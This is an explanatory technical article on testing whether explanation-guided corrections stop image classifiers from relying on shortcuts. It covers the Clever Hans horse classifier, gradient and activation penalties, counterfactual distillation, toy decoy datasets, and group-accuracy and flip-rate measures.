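# Testing whether explanation-based corrections to AI models generalise

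## What an explanation-based correction is, and what it would mean for it to generalise

Machine-learning models trained on labelled examples can score well by using features that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers can sometimes identify such a feature with an explanation method, which estimates which parts of an input, or which of the model's internal activations, drive a prediction. An explanation-based correction is a change to the model, its training or its data, guided by such an explanation and meant to stop the model from relying on the feature. Testing whether the correction holds on new data is harder than measuring ordinary accuracy, because ordinary test data tend to contain the same misleading feature as the training data.

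### The horse classifier

In a well-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which models have to recognise twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local image patches statistically and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The paper's 2019 preprint reports each model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks pictures of a given object above the rest. The two scored almost the same on horses, with 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network, but over all twenty classes the network led by 72.12% to 59.99%.

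To see what each model used, the researchers computed attribution maps. An attribution map is an explanation that scores each part of an input for its influence on the prediction, and it is usually drawn as a heatmap. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the model's output $f(x)$ backwards through the layers until every pixel $p$ has a relevance $R_p$, with $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organisers had crawled the images automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a watermark, and that nobody noticed for years.

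A heatmap gives only a hypothesis about what the model uses, so the researchers edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer found a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output. This does not show that deep networks in general ignore the tag, since *How Much Can I Trust You* (2020) reports high relevance on the same tag in a VGG16, another deep network trained on the same benchmark.

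The copyright tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. By this definition, it is a shortcut even for a network that ignores it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for a model's actual reliance on such a feature, and calls the pattern in the data a spurious correlation. Under both definitions, what counts as a shortcut depends on the task. In the survey's example, a watery background is a shortcut if the aim is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, but a valid feature if the aim is to classify them by habitat. The survey also separates correlations created by sampling, like the one between the copyright tag and the label, from correlations that exist in the world, like waterbirds on water. A correlation created by sampling will probably be absent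 from the next dataset, but waterbirds will still appear on water.

Suppose an engineer repairs the horse classifier by painting over the tags in the training pictures and retraining. The new heatmap no longer highlights the corner, and the benchmark score stays near 80%, but neither result settles whether the repair worked. The test photographs carry the same tags, so a model that still used them would also score well. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), validation and test splits often share the training data's spurious correlations, and average accuracy then overstates how well the model generalises. The heatmap is weak evidence too, since an explanation can match human expectations (plausibility) without reflecting what drives the prediction (fidelity). *Reveal to Revise* (2023) therefore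 includes re-evaluation as a separate step, after finding the weakness, locating the artefact in the input and revising the model. This step checks both performance and the model's remaining sensitivity to the artefact.

### Four ways to make the correction

Painting over the tags changes the input pixels. Other corrections change the training loss, the model's internal activations, or the set of labelled examples.

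The penalty on attribution changes the loss. It needs a rationale mask, the region of an input that a person, or the dataset's construction, marks as relevant to the task. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives the "right for the right reasons" loss, which he had published with Hughes and Doshi-Velez the year before:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regularisation}}$$

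Here $n$ runs over examples, $k$ over classes, $d$ over input dimensions such as pixels, and $i$ over the model's parameters $\theta$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the true label $y$ a high predicted probability $\hat{y}$. The derivative in the middle term measures how much the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes would change if pixel $d$ changed slightly. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise, so $A$ is the complement of the rationale mask, and the term penalises only sensitivity outside the mask. The last term keeps the parameters small. Ross advises choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms have similar orders of magnitude.

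For the horse pictures, $A$ would be 1 on the tag. Ross shrinks the gradients on irrelevant pixels but not on relevant ones, because nobody knows how large the relevant gradients should be, and far from the decision boundary they ought to be small anyway. He prefers a soft penalty to deletion because people draw masks imprecisely. However, the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the tag, so a model could have a flat response around each training picture and still react to a large change such as deleting the tag. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) see no general guarantee that an extra loss term corrects the model's use of its inputs, because earlier work had shown that one can manipulate a model to produce almost arbitrary attribution maps while its predictions stay the same.

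Training on masked inputs avoids gradients altogether. In the version that Anders and colleagues describe, a person looks at explanations during training, copies the examples that contain the artefact, and replaces the artefact in the copies with noise or another pattern. The model then trains on these examples with an ordinary loss. If the engineer adds tag-free copies but keeps the originals, the model sees horses without tags, but every tagged picture in the training set still shows a horse, so the model could fail on the Ferrari exactly as before. And if patches of noise appear only in horse pictures, the noise becomes a shortcut.

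Neither masks nor noise patches help much when the shortcut has no location, such as a difference in brightness between two X-ray machines. The ClArC methods (for Class Artifact Compensation) work on the model's internal activations instead. Let $a(x)$ be the vector of activations that input $x$ produces at some layer. A concept direction is a direction $h$ in that space that stands for one feature; the literature calls it a concept activation vector. To find one, researchers collect examples with the feature ($t=1$) and without it ($t=0$). The common recipe trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and takes its weight vector. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, prefer a direction built from the covariance of activations and labels,

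$$h = \sum_{x,t} (a(x)-\bar{a})(t-\bar{t}),$$

where the bars denote means. They could check it, because they had inserted the artefacts themselves and could measure how the activations really moved. In a VGG-16 network the covariance direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average true change, and the directions from classifiers and regressions stayed below 0.6. A correction along a badly aligned direction suppresses partly the wrong thing.

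With $h$ in hand there are several choices. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) shifts the activations at test time, $a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)h$, and picks $\gamma(x)$ so that the component along $h$ equals its average over clean examples. If that average is $z$, then $\gamma(x) = (z - a(x)\cdot h)/\lVert h\rVert^2$. The model needs no retraining. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) does the reverse during fine-tuning: it pushes every example, of whatever class, to the average of the examples with the artefact, so that the artefact stops distinguishing the classes. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, carries Ross's idea over to the activations and adds the penalty

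$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network above the chosen layer. The layers up to and including that one must stay frozen, otherwise $h$ would lose its meaning as training went on. An engineer can also restrict the penalty to one class, so that "horse" ignores copyright tags while some other class goes on using printed text.

A mask can't isolate a spurious feature that covers the whole image. Dreyer and colleagues tested such a case by brightening the hand X-rays of a single class in a bone-age dataset, then brightening every image in a test set. The uncorrected VGG-16 scored 49.8% on this test set. Ross's penalty, with a mask that had to cover the whole image, left the score at 49.8%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%.

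Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training examples. It uses counterfactuals, which are minimally altered versions of inputs that flip the model's prediction. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025), a generative model produces counterfactuals for the training images, and a teacher compares each one with its original to judge whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data under its original label. (The paper's pseudocode adds only these false counterfactuals, but its text describes adding the true ones as well, under the new label.) The classifier then retrains with its normal loss, and the cycle repeats. On the horse task, the generator would presumably erase the tag to flip the prediction from "horse" to "not horse",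 the teacher would see that the horse was still there, and the tagless picture would be added as a horse. A Ferrari with an added tag would be added as a car. The method can therefore address both halves of the problem without anyone having to name the shortcut in advance.

The method does need a good teacher. Bender and colleagues pasted a copyright tag onto portraits of celebrities so that its opacity was correlated with whether the person smiled, and then corrected a smile classifier with 1,000 examples. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of smile and tag rose from 51.3% to 79.6%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC. In most of their experiments, though, the teacher was another model, trained on an extended dataset without the artificial correlation. The competing methods received perfect labels for the shortcut. Both the teacher and the labels provide privileged information, but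 of different kinds, so it is hard to say which gave the larger advantage.

### Three things "it generalises" can mean

An engineer who says the repaired horse classifier generalises could be making any of three claims, and a test that supports one may provide no evidence about the others.

The narrowest claim is that the correction holds on new photographs in which the same tag no longer goes with horses. Testing this requires pictures that were not used to find the tag or choose the repair, and the uncorrected model must be tested on the same pictures. *Towards Fixing Clever Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the first CFKD paper, proposes building such a set by either altering the data or resampling them. Cutting and pasting tags keeps the rest of the picture constant but may leave traces of retouching. Selecting real photographs avoids those traces, but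 untagged horses may differ from tagged ones in other ways. The set should include both horses without tags and other objects with tags, because a repair can correct the model's errors on one group but not the other. A successful repair might lower the score on the original benchmark, because the tag did help the model identify horses there.

Dreyer and colleagues' timestamp experiment is close to this design. They stamped a date onto the ImageNet images of one class, trained a VGG-16, and later stamped every image in a test set. Accuracy on the stamped set was 43.5% before correction and 62.6% after RR-ClArC, compared with 68.5% on the clean set. The correction therefore generalised to new images, but left accuracy about six points below the clean score. The stamped set tests how the model handles the timestamp on images of other classes. It is harder to tell how the model handles images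 of the original class without the timestamp, because the clean score averages that class with all the others.

A broader claim is that the correction still works when the shortcut changes in strength or form, such as when the tag comes from another photographer, sits in another corner or is printed more faintly. The horse data already include such variation. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the attribution maps, tags in portrait-format and landscape-format pictures appeared as two separate strategies. A repair fitted to landscape pictures might miss the portrait cluster, and only a test on variants not used in the repair would reveal this.

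To test whether a correction method works at different strengths, meaning how reliably the tag goes with the label, researchers need to change the strength in the training data and repeat the whole correction. For a fixed model, changing the proportion of tagged horses in the test set only reweights accuracies that the narrow test has already measured for each group. Bender and colleagues repeated the correction at different strengths and found that CFKD stayed very stable on a synthetic task with coloured squares and fairly stable on the smile task, even when tag and label coincided perfectly, while RR-ClArC deteriorated sharply as the correlation rose. This is good evidence that CFKD works at many strengths, but not that one corrected model will cope with a tag it has never seen.

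The most ambitious claim is that the corrected model also does better in new environments with other shortcuts. The horse pictures give reason to doubt this. Besides the tag, the clustering found a strategy based on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), which treated horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures, found high scores for bars, grids and fences as well as for the watermark. A classifier that loses the tag may rely more on fences. To support the ambitious claim, researchers would need to show that the corrected model outperforms the uncorrected one on photographs from a different source, with shortcuts that nobody targeted.

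Bender and colleagues found that CFKD still improved accuracy when they set the planted correlation to zero, which hints that explanation-based corrections can generalise. They infer that some of the gain must come from knowledge about other, unknown confounders. That may be right, but their teacher had learned from more data than the student, and a better-informed teacher could raise accuracy without removing any particular shortcut. The test images also came from the same datasets as before, so the result does not test generalisation to a new environment.

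## Toy datasets with planted confounds

Even the narrowest of these claims is hard to test on the horse photographs, because tagged and untagged pictures may differ in other ways too. Researchers therefore often begin with a planted confound, a shortcut they put into the data themselves, so they know where it is and how strongly it predicts the label. The timestamps on ImageNet pictures and the tags on celebrity portraits were planted confounds in otherwise realistic photographs. Toy datasets also simplify the task, so a small network can learn it within minutes and researchers can repeat the experiment many times.

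### How to build a toy test

1. Choose a task that an ordinary network can learn, such as naming handwritten digits.
2. Add a cue to the training images and tie it to the label, either always or with a fixed probability.
3. Make a shifted test set, in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For comparison, keep a matched test set, in which the cue predicts the label as it did in training.
4. Train an ordinary model and check that it relies on the cue. Its accuracy should be high on the matched set and much lower on the shifted set.
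5. Correct the model, or train a new one with the correction built in.
6. Test the corrected model on the shifted set, next to the uncorrected model and a model that trained without the cue.

The check on the uncorrected model is essential because a model that ignored the cue would have nothing to correct, and even a useless correction would score well on the shifted set. The model trained without the cue shows roughly how much accuracy a correction could restore.

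### Decoy MNIST

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a dataset that many later papers reuse or adapt. They started from MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and put a 4×4-pixel square in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training data, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit and 255 is white, so a 0 always comes with a white square, a 3 with a light grey one (180) and a 9 with a nearly black one (30). In the test data, the shade is random.

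Their network was small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST it scored 98% in training and 96% on the test set, but on Decoy MNIST it scored 99.6% and 55%. The gap on plain MNIST was only about two points, so ordinary overfitting can't explain a gap of more than forty. The explanations suggested that the square was responsible. For one 7 that the network classified as a 3, both the input gradients and LIME (a method that hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions) highlighted the square.

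A score of 55% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had also learned something about digits. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the cue not being very simple and partly to the digits not being very hard. To use the cue, the network has to read a shade from any of four corners and divide a single brightness scale into ten bands.

They then trained the same network with their gradient penalty, marking each square's pixels as irrelevant. Test accuracy rose to the level the network reached on plain MNIST.

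Several datasets now share the name "Decoy MNIST", so results from different papers are not always comparable. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners, which removes the uncertainty about where to look. Its model scored 98.7% without the squares and 72.5% with them. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), the cue is a coloured image beside the digit, and the two swap places at random. Its authors think this difference probably explains why their results disagree with an earlier paper's.

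The score also depends on how experimenters break the link between cue and label. If the random shades in a test set come from the same ten values used in training, one square in ten still matches its digit by chance. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* gives each test image a cue that belongs to a different label, so a model that follows the cue is always wrong.

Ross and colleagues removed the cue in another dataset, Iris-Cancer, which joins four measurements of iris flowers to thirty measurements from breast cancer data. The flower measurements are the cue, since they help to predict the class. Removing them lowered average test accuracy from 92% to 81% before correction, but barely changed it after correction. This test shows how much the accuracy depends on the cue, but not what the model does when the cue indicates the wrong class.

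### Six corrections on two decoy datasets

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six corrections on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the same squares to small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. They trained a small convolutional network on 60,000 images, tested it on 10,000 images whose squares had random shades, and ran each experiment five times. In the main comparison, every training image came with an exact mask.

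Four of the corrections penalise attribution on the square but calculate it differently. RRR is Ross's gradient penalty. RRR-G uses Grad-CAM, a coarse attribution map computed from the last convolutional layer. RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the model. CDEP uses contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output into the contribution of a chosen region and that of everything else. HINT instead rewards attribution on the digit or garment. CE (counterexamples) adds a copy of each training image, with the square's pixels randomised in the copy.

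| Model | Decoy MNIST, test accuracy (%) | Decoy Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| Uncorrected | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 2.5 |
| RRR | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 89.4 ± 0.4 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 4.0 |
| RBR | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.8 |
| CDEP | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 3.5 |
| HINT | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| CE | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.8 |

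The uncorrected network scored 78.9% on Decoy MNIST, far above the 55% that Ross and colleagues' network scored. The squares follow the same rule in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the architecture and training. A gain in percentage points therefore means little without the baseline from the same experiment.

On the digits, every correction recovered most of the 20 points of test accuracy lost to the squares. On the clothes, RRR-G and CDEP stayed 10.5 and 12.4 points below the network trained without squares, so Friedrich and colleagues are generous in concluding that every method except HINT recovered the test accuracy. The penalty may have made the clothes themselves harder to learn, since RRR-G and CDEP reached only about 90% on the training images, compared with 98.7% for the network trained without squares. HINT rewards attribution on the garment but doesn't penalise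 it elsewhere, and its accuracy of 99.0% in training and 58.2% on the test set is what one would expect from a network that still relies on the square.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using accuracy on the test set. The corrections were also active from the start of training, so the results show only that they can prevent reliance on the square. To test whether they can also undo it, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they trained the network normally for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, before switching the correction on. They report that the network recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR.

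RRR's results show that a correction can work when the experimenters know the cue and the mask covers it exactly. The squares no longer lowered the network's accuracy on digits and clothes, which matched that of a network trained without the squares. A failure is harder to interpret. With masks that covered only half of each garment, HINT was 21 points more accurate on the clothes than the uncorrected network, although complete masks had not helped. Its failure with complete masks may therefore be due more to unstable training than to a flaw in the idea.

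Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that covered only half of each square. The unmasked half still indicated the class, yet RRR improved on the uncorrected network by 19.6 points on the digits, compared with 19.9 with complete masks. On the clothes, its gain fell from 31.1 points to 24.2. CE's gain on the clothes fell much further, from 29.4 points to 3.4, because every copy meant to break the link between square and class still contained half of the square. The researchers describe incomplete and correct masks as nearly equal for all the methods, which is inconsistent with their own results for CE.

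Even these imperfect masks came from people who knew where the squares were, so nobody in the experiment had to find the shortcut. Ross and colleagues also corrected a network without masks. They trained a first network, then trained a second with a penalty on sensitivity to the pixels that had most influenced the first. The second network recovered the baseline accuracy on Decoy MNIST. This is encouraging, but the procedure produces a series of models, and somebody still has to decide which one uses the right features.

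Exact masks also allow a simpler solution, which is to black out all four corners of every training and test image. This would delete the cue and remove little of any digit. Ross's penalty is meant to cope with imprecise masks better than deletion does, but a test with exact masks can't show whether it does. Success on squares also doesn't establish that the method works on natural shortcuts. When Friedrich and colleagues applied the same six corrections to ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches beside some lesions, none raised the test accuracy.

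### Squares

In Decoy MNIST, the test accuracy shows that a network relies on the square, but not how it weighs the square against the digit. Delzer and Bender use a dataset called Squares, in which this weighting is visible. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a small red square at a random position on a plain background, with mild noise. The two relevant features are the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background, each a number between 0 and 1. The class depends only on the square, which is dark (below 0.5) in class A and bright in class B, and the background is the shortcut.

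A group contains all examples that share both a class and a value of the shortcut, which here is the background, so the dataset has four groups. In the symmetric version, dark squares on bright backgrounds and bright squares on dark backgrounds each make up 49% of the training data. The other two combinations each make up 1%, or eight of the 800 training images. In these minority groups, the usual link between background and class does not hold. The test set has 400 images from each group.

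With these proportions, a model that used only the background would be right on 98% of data that resemble the training set and 50% of the balanced test set, with no correct answers in the minority groups. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, came very close to these scores. Its accuracy was 97.5% on validation data with the same proportions as the training set. On the test set, its average group accuracy (the mean of the accuracies in the four groups) was 51.1%, and its worst-group accuracy (the lowest of the four) was 1.8%. It classified every training image correctly, even in the minority groups, presumably because it had memorised the sixteen exceptions. A minority group's training accuracy therefore can't show whether a model has learned the shortcut.

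Because two numbers define each image, Delzer and Bender could generate images for a grid of brightness values and plot the network's output at each point. With the square's brightness on the horizontal axis and the background's on the vertical axis, a network that used only the square would have a vertical decision boundary at 0.5. The uncorrected network's boundary was nearly horizontal. After a correction, researchers can redraw the plot to see which parts of the boundary, if any, have turned towards vertical.

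In the asymmetric version of Squares, the background is a reliable shortcut for only one class. Dark squares appear equally often on both backgrounds, but 98% of bright squares appear on a bright one. A dark background therefore almost guarantees a dark square (class A), while a bright background leaves the class uncertain, so the network has to use the square as well. The uncorrected network still misclassified most bright squares on dark backgrounds. Its accuracy on that group, the worst, was 12.0%, while its average group accuracy was 68.1%. Per-group accuracy matters here because the average alone could be mistaken for mediocre performance on a hard task.

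### Customised Fashion-MNIST

Decoy MNIST and Squares each contain a single kind of cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset in which they could change the kind of cue while keeping the task the same. They cut garments out of Fashion-MNIST images, resized and rotated them, and pasted them at random positions onto photographs from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten categories such as cars and birds. The model has to name the garment. The rationale mask consists of every pixel brighter than 32 in the original garment image and moves with the garment, so it is exact by construction.

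The dataset has three versions with shortcuts and one clean version. The patch version has a coloured square in the upper left corner, which imitates the markers and border artefacts in images of skin lesions. In the background version, the category of the background photograph correlates with the garment, as surroundings often correlate with objects in natural pictures. The colour version tints the whole image, as a particular scanner or laboratory might.

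In each of these versions, the cue matches the garment with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Each dataset has 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and two test sets of 5,000 images each, one matched and one shifted. For the shifted test set, Dembinsky and colleagues lower the probability to 0.1, which is chance with ten classes.

They checked in two ways that their uncorrected models had learned the shortcuts. One was to compare accuracy on the two test sets. As the correlation increased, the accuracy of an uncorrected ResNet-18 rose on the matched set and fell on the shifted set, most steeply for patches and tints. The fall is hard to explain without the shortcut. The rise alone would be weak evidence, because a model can improve on the matched set for other reasons.

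In the other check, the researchers showed the network garments on a uniform background, and then cues without any garment. In the images without garments, the cue always matched the label, so a network that had learned the cue perfectly could score 100%. When the cue was a patch, the network did better on the cue alone than on the garment alone at every correlation, even at 0.5, where the patch was wrong for half of the training images. With backgrounds and tints, it relied mostly on the garment at the lowest correlation, and relied more on the cue as the correlation rose.

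If an experimenter makes such an image by cutting a garment out of a photograph, the network may recognise the garment from the outline of the hole. A high score on isolated cues shows only that the network has learned which class goes with which cue. The shifted test set measures whether the network follows the cue when the image also contains a garment from a different class.

### The settings an experimenter controls

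These datasets differ in how strongly the cue correlates with the label, how many training examples go against that correlation, how simple the cue is, and whether a mask can separate the cue from the object. Each of these differences can change which corrections appear to work.

The stronger the correlation, the more useful the cue is during training. In Decoy MNIST the shade always matches the digit in training, so a network can fit the labels using either one, and only the mask distinguishes them. When the correlation is weaker, a network that uses only the cue misclassifies some training examples, which raises its loss even without a mask. Correlation strengths are comparable only between datasets with the same number of classes. A cue that is right half the time is no better than chance with two balanced classes, but with ten it is right five times as often as chance.

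Whether a mask can separate the cue from the object matters most for corrections that work on regions of the image. A mask around the garment excludes a corner patch or a background photograph, but it can't exclude a tint that colours the garment too. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training on images that show only the garment helped most with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less reliably with tints. Testing the method only on Decoy MNIST would not reveal this limit.

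To study the simplicity of a cue, an experimenter has to keep its strength constant. Ross and colleagues did this with images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Each rule predicts the class perfectly, yet the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it, probably because there are only four ways for the corners to match but 24 ways for the three top pixels to differ.

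The researchers made the network switch to the top-row rule by penalising it for relying on the corners. This took masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 masks were enough when every training batch included some of them. The corner rule is a shortcut only because the experimenter chose the top-row rule as the task.

More complex cues show a similar pattern, although the comparison is less controlled. Delzer and Bender trained another network to recognise blond hair in portraits, with gender as the shortcut and the same 98% correlation and number of images as in Squares. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 1.8% on Squares. They attribute the difference to the complexity of gender as a visual feature, which a network has to infer from hair, beard, make-up and face shape. That is plausible, but the task changed too, and hair colour may be easier to learn than the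 brightness of a small square.

The number of examples that break the link depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images in customised Fashion-MNIST have a cue that contradicts the garment. Squares has 16 such images, and Decoy MNIST has none. This number also limits which other methods can be compared. Deep feature reweighting, which does not use explanations, retrains the last layer of a network on equal numbers of images from every group. On Squares it had 32 images, eight from each group, and it can't run if a group is empty. A penalty with a mask needs no examples that break the link, so making the cue perfectly predictive gives the explanation-based correction an advantage.

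## Measuring whether the model's behaviour changed

If a correction works, the model should make fewer mistakes on inputs where the shortcut points to the wrong class. It may also make more mistakes where the shortcut points to the right one, so overall accuracy can stay the same or even fall when the correction has worked.

### Accuracy by test set and by group

For a test set $T$, accuracy is the share of examples whose predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ equals the true class $y$:

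$$\text{Acc}(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x)=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers compute this on a matched and a shifted test set, before and after the correction.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Stable but Wrong* that doesn't involve a correction. They selected chest X-rays so that every image of an enlarged heart used one projection (the direction in which the rays pass through the body) and every normal image used the other. Their model scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern, and about 40% when they swapped the projections. A model that used only the projection would have scored 0% on the swapped images, so this model had probably also learned something else.

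Accuracy can also be computed in each group. Let $a_g$ be the accuracy in group $g$, $w_g$ the group's share of the test set, and $G$ the number of groups. Then

$$\text{Acc}(T)=\sum_g w_g a_g,\qquad \text{average group accuracy}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g,\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g a_g.$$

Ordinary accuracy gives large groups more weight, while average group accuracy counts every group equally. The two are the same if the test set has the same number of examples from each group.

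### A worked example

Suppose the data have the same four groups as the symmetric version of Squares, with the background as the shortcut. One model uses only the background, and a second, corrected model makes some errors in every group.

| | Share of matched data | Shortcut-only model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square, bright background | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Dark square, dark background | 1% | 0% | 80% |
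| Bright square, bright background | 1% | 0% | 70% |
| Bright square, dark background | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| **Accuracy on matched data** | | 98% | 89.7% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 82.5% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 70% |

The corrected model's accuracy on matched data is $0.49\times 90 + 0.01\times 80 + 0.01\times 70 + 0.49\times 90 = 89.7$, 8.3 points lower than before. In 1,000 matched images, it gets 98 fewer right in the two large groups and 15 more right in the two small ones. In 1,000 images split evenly between the groups, it gets 50 fewer right in the large groups and 375 more right in the small ones.

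The fall in accuracy on matched data is not in itself a failure, because the shortcut does help there, as the copyright tag did on the horse pictures. In their garment experiments, Dembinsky and colleagues found that gains on the shifted test set often came with unchanged or lower accuracy on the matched one, especially when the cue was strongly correlated with the garment.

The value of the exchange depends on how often the link breaks in use. Let $m$ be the share of cases in the two minority groups combined, split evenly between them. The shortcut-only model's accuracy is $1-m$ and the corrected model's is $0.9-0.15m$, so the corrected model is more accurate once $m$ exceeds about 12%. If $m$ stays at 2% and all errors are equally serious, the correction makes the model worse.

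The fall in accuracy would also be a failure if it were larger than the loss of the shortcut can explain. To check this, researchers can compare the corrected model with one trained on data in which background and class are unrelated. If that model scored 97% in every group, the corrected model's 90% in the large groups would suggest that the correction had damaged useful features too. If accuracy on the shifted set doesn't rise, the correction has produced no gain to offset the loss. Dembinsky and colleagues came close to this result when they combined four training objectives. The combination often lowered matched accuracy by a comparatively large amount and didn't reliably keep the best gains of the individual objectives.

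### When the group measures disagree

Average and worst-group accuracy can rank corrections differently. On symmetric Squares, Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO, which doesn't use explanations and gives more weight in training to groups with high loss. It raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% and average group accuracy from 51.1% to 61.3%. P-ClArC, the projection method, reached 37.3% in the worst group and 78.6% on average. Delzer and Bender use average group accuracy as their main measure because it doesn't assume that any group matters more than another.

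Worst-group accuracy has to be compared with chance as well as with zero. Random guessing would score about 50% in every group of a two-class task. Group DRO's 50.3% is far enough above zero to show that the background no longer determined nearly all of the model's answers in its worst group, but it is too close to chance to show that the model had learned to use the square there.

Both measures need a label for the shortcut in every test image. Where nobody has recorded one, researchers can try to infer it by clustering attribution maps, the technique that separated the strategies in the horse pictures. Delzer and Bender tried this on the training and validation images of their smile task, where the shortcut is the opacity of a copyright tag. Only six of the 30 images they assigned to one minority group belonged there, and the other 24 came from a majority group of the same class. They used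 the true labels for their test scores, but if a test used labels this poor, a model that relied only on the shortcut would score 80% in this supposed minority group instead of 0%.

### Changing only the shortcut

Pasting the copyright tag onto the Ferrari was a flip test on a single picture. On a whole test set, researchers make a copy $x_i'$ of each image $x_i$ in which they add or remove only the shortcut. The flip rate is the share of predictions that change:

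$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i')\neq\hat{y}(x_i)].$$

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on small colour photographs in ten classes, with a 4×4-pixel patch added to the automobile images. When they later added the patch to test images of other classes, 33.5% of the predictions changed. In a comparable model trained without the patch, 1.2% changed, presumably because covering a few pixels can change a borderline prediction. A correction should therefore aim to reduce this rate to about 1% rather than zero.

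They then trained the model further on unpatched automobiles and patched images of other classes, all with their true labels. The flip rate fell to about 10%. This correction used counterexamples that the experimenters designed rather than an explanation, but the flip rate measures both kinds of correction the same way.

A model that always predicts the same class never flips, so a low flip rate doesn't mean the predictions are right. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on automobiles, which rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Their flip rate counts a change from "cat" to "dog" the same as one from "cat" to "automobile", although only the second follows the patch. It also misses cases where the patch makes the model less confident without changing the predicted class.

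The edit has to be realistic, or the model may react to the editing instead of the shortcut. Delzer and Bender warn that deep networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, and that a barely visible perturbation can flip a prediction without changing any meaningful feature. Adding a patch is easy, but changing only a person's gender in a portrait, or only the colour cast that a hospital's equipment gives to a tissue image, is much harder. Inspection may not reveal a bad edit. Delzer and Bender generated altered tissue images for CFKD that looked plausible to them, yet in one version of the dataset the correction left average group accuracy at 75.4%, and they couldn't work out why.

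### Showing the object and the shortcut separately

Dembinsky and colleagues' tests with isolated garments and isolated cues give another measure, which they call foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{FG}} - A_{\text{SC}}.$$

$A_{\text{FG}}$ is accuracy on images that show only the garment, and $A_{\text{SC}}$ is accuracy on images that show only the cue. A positive value means the model does better with the garment alone.

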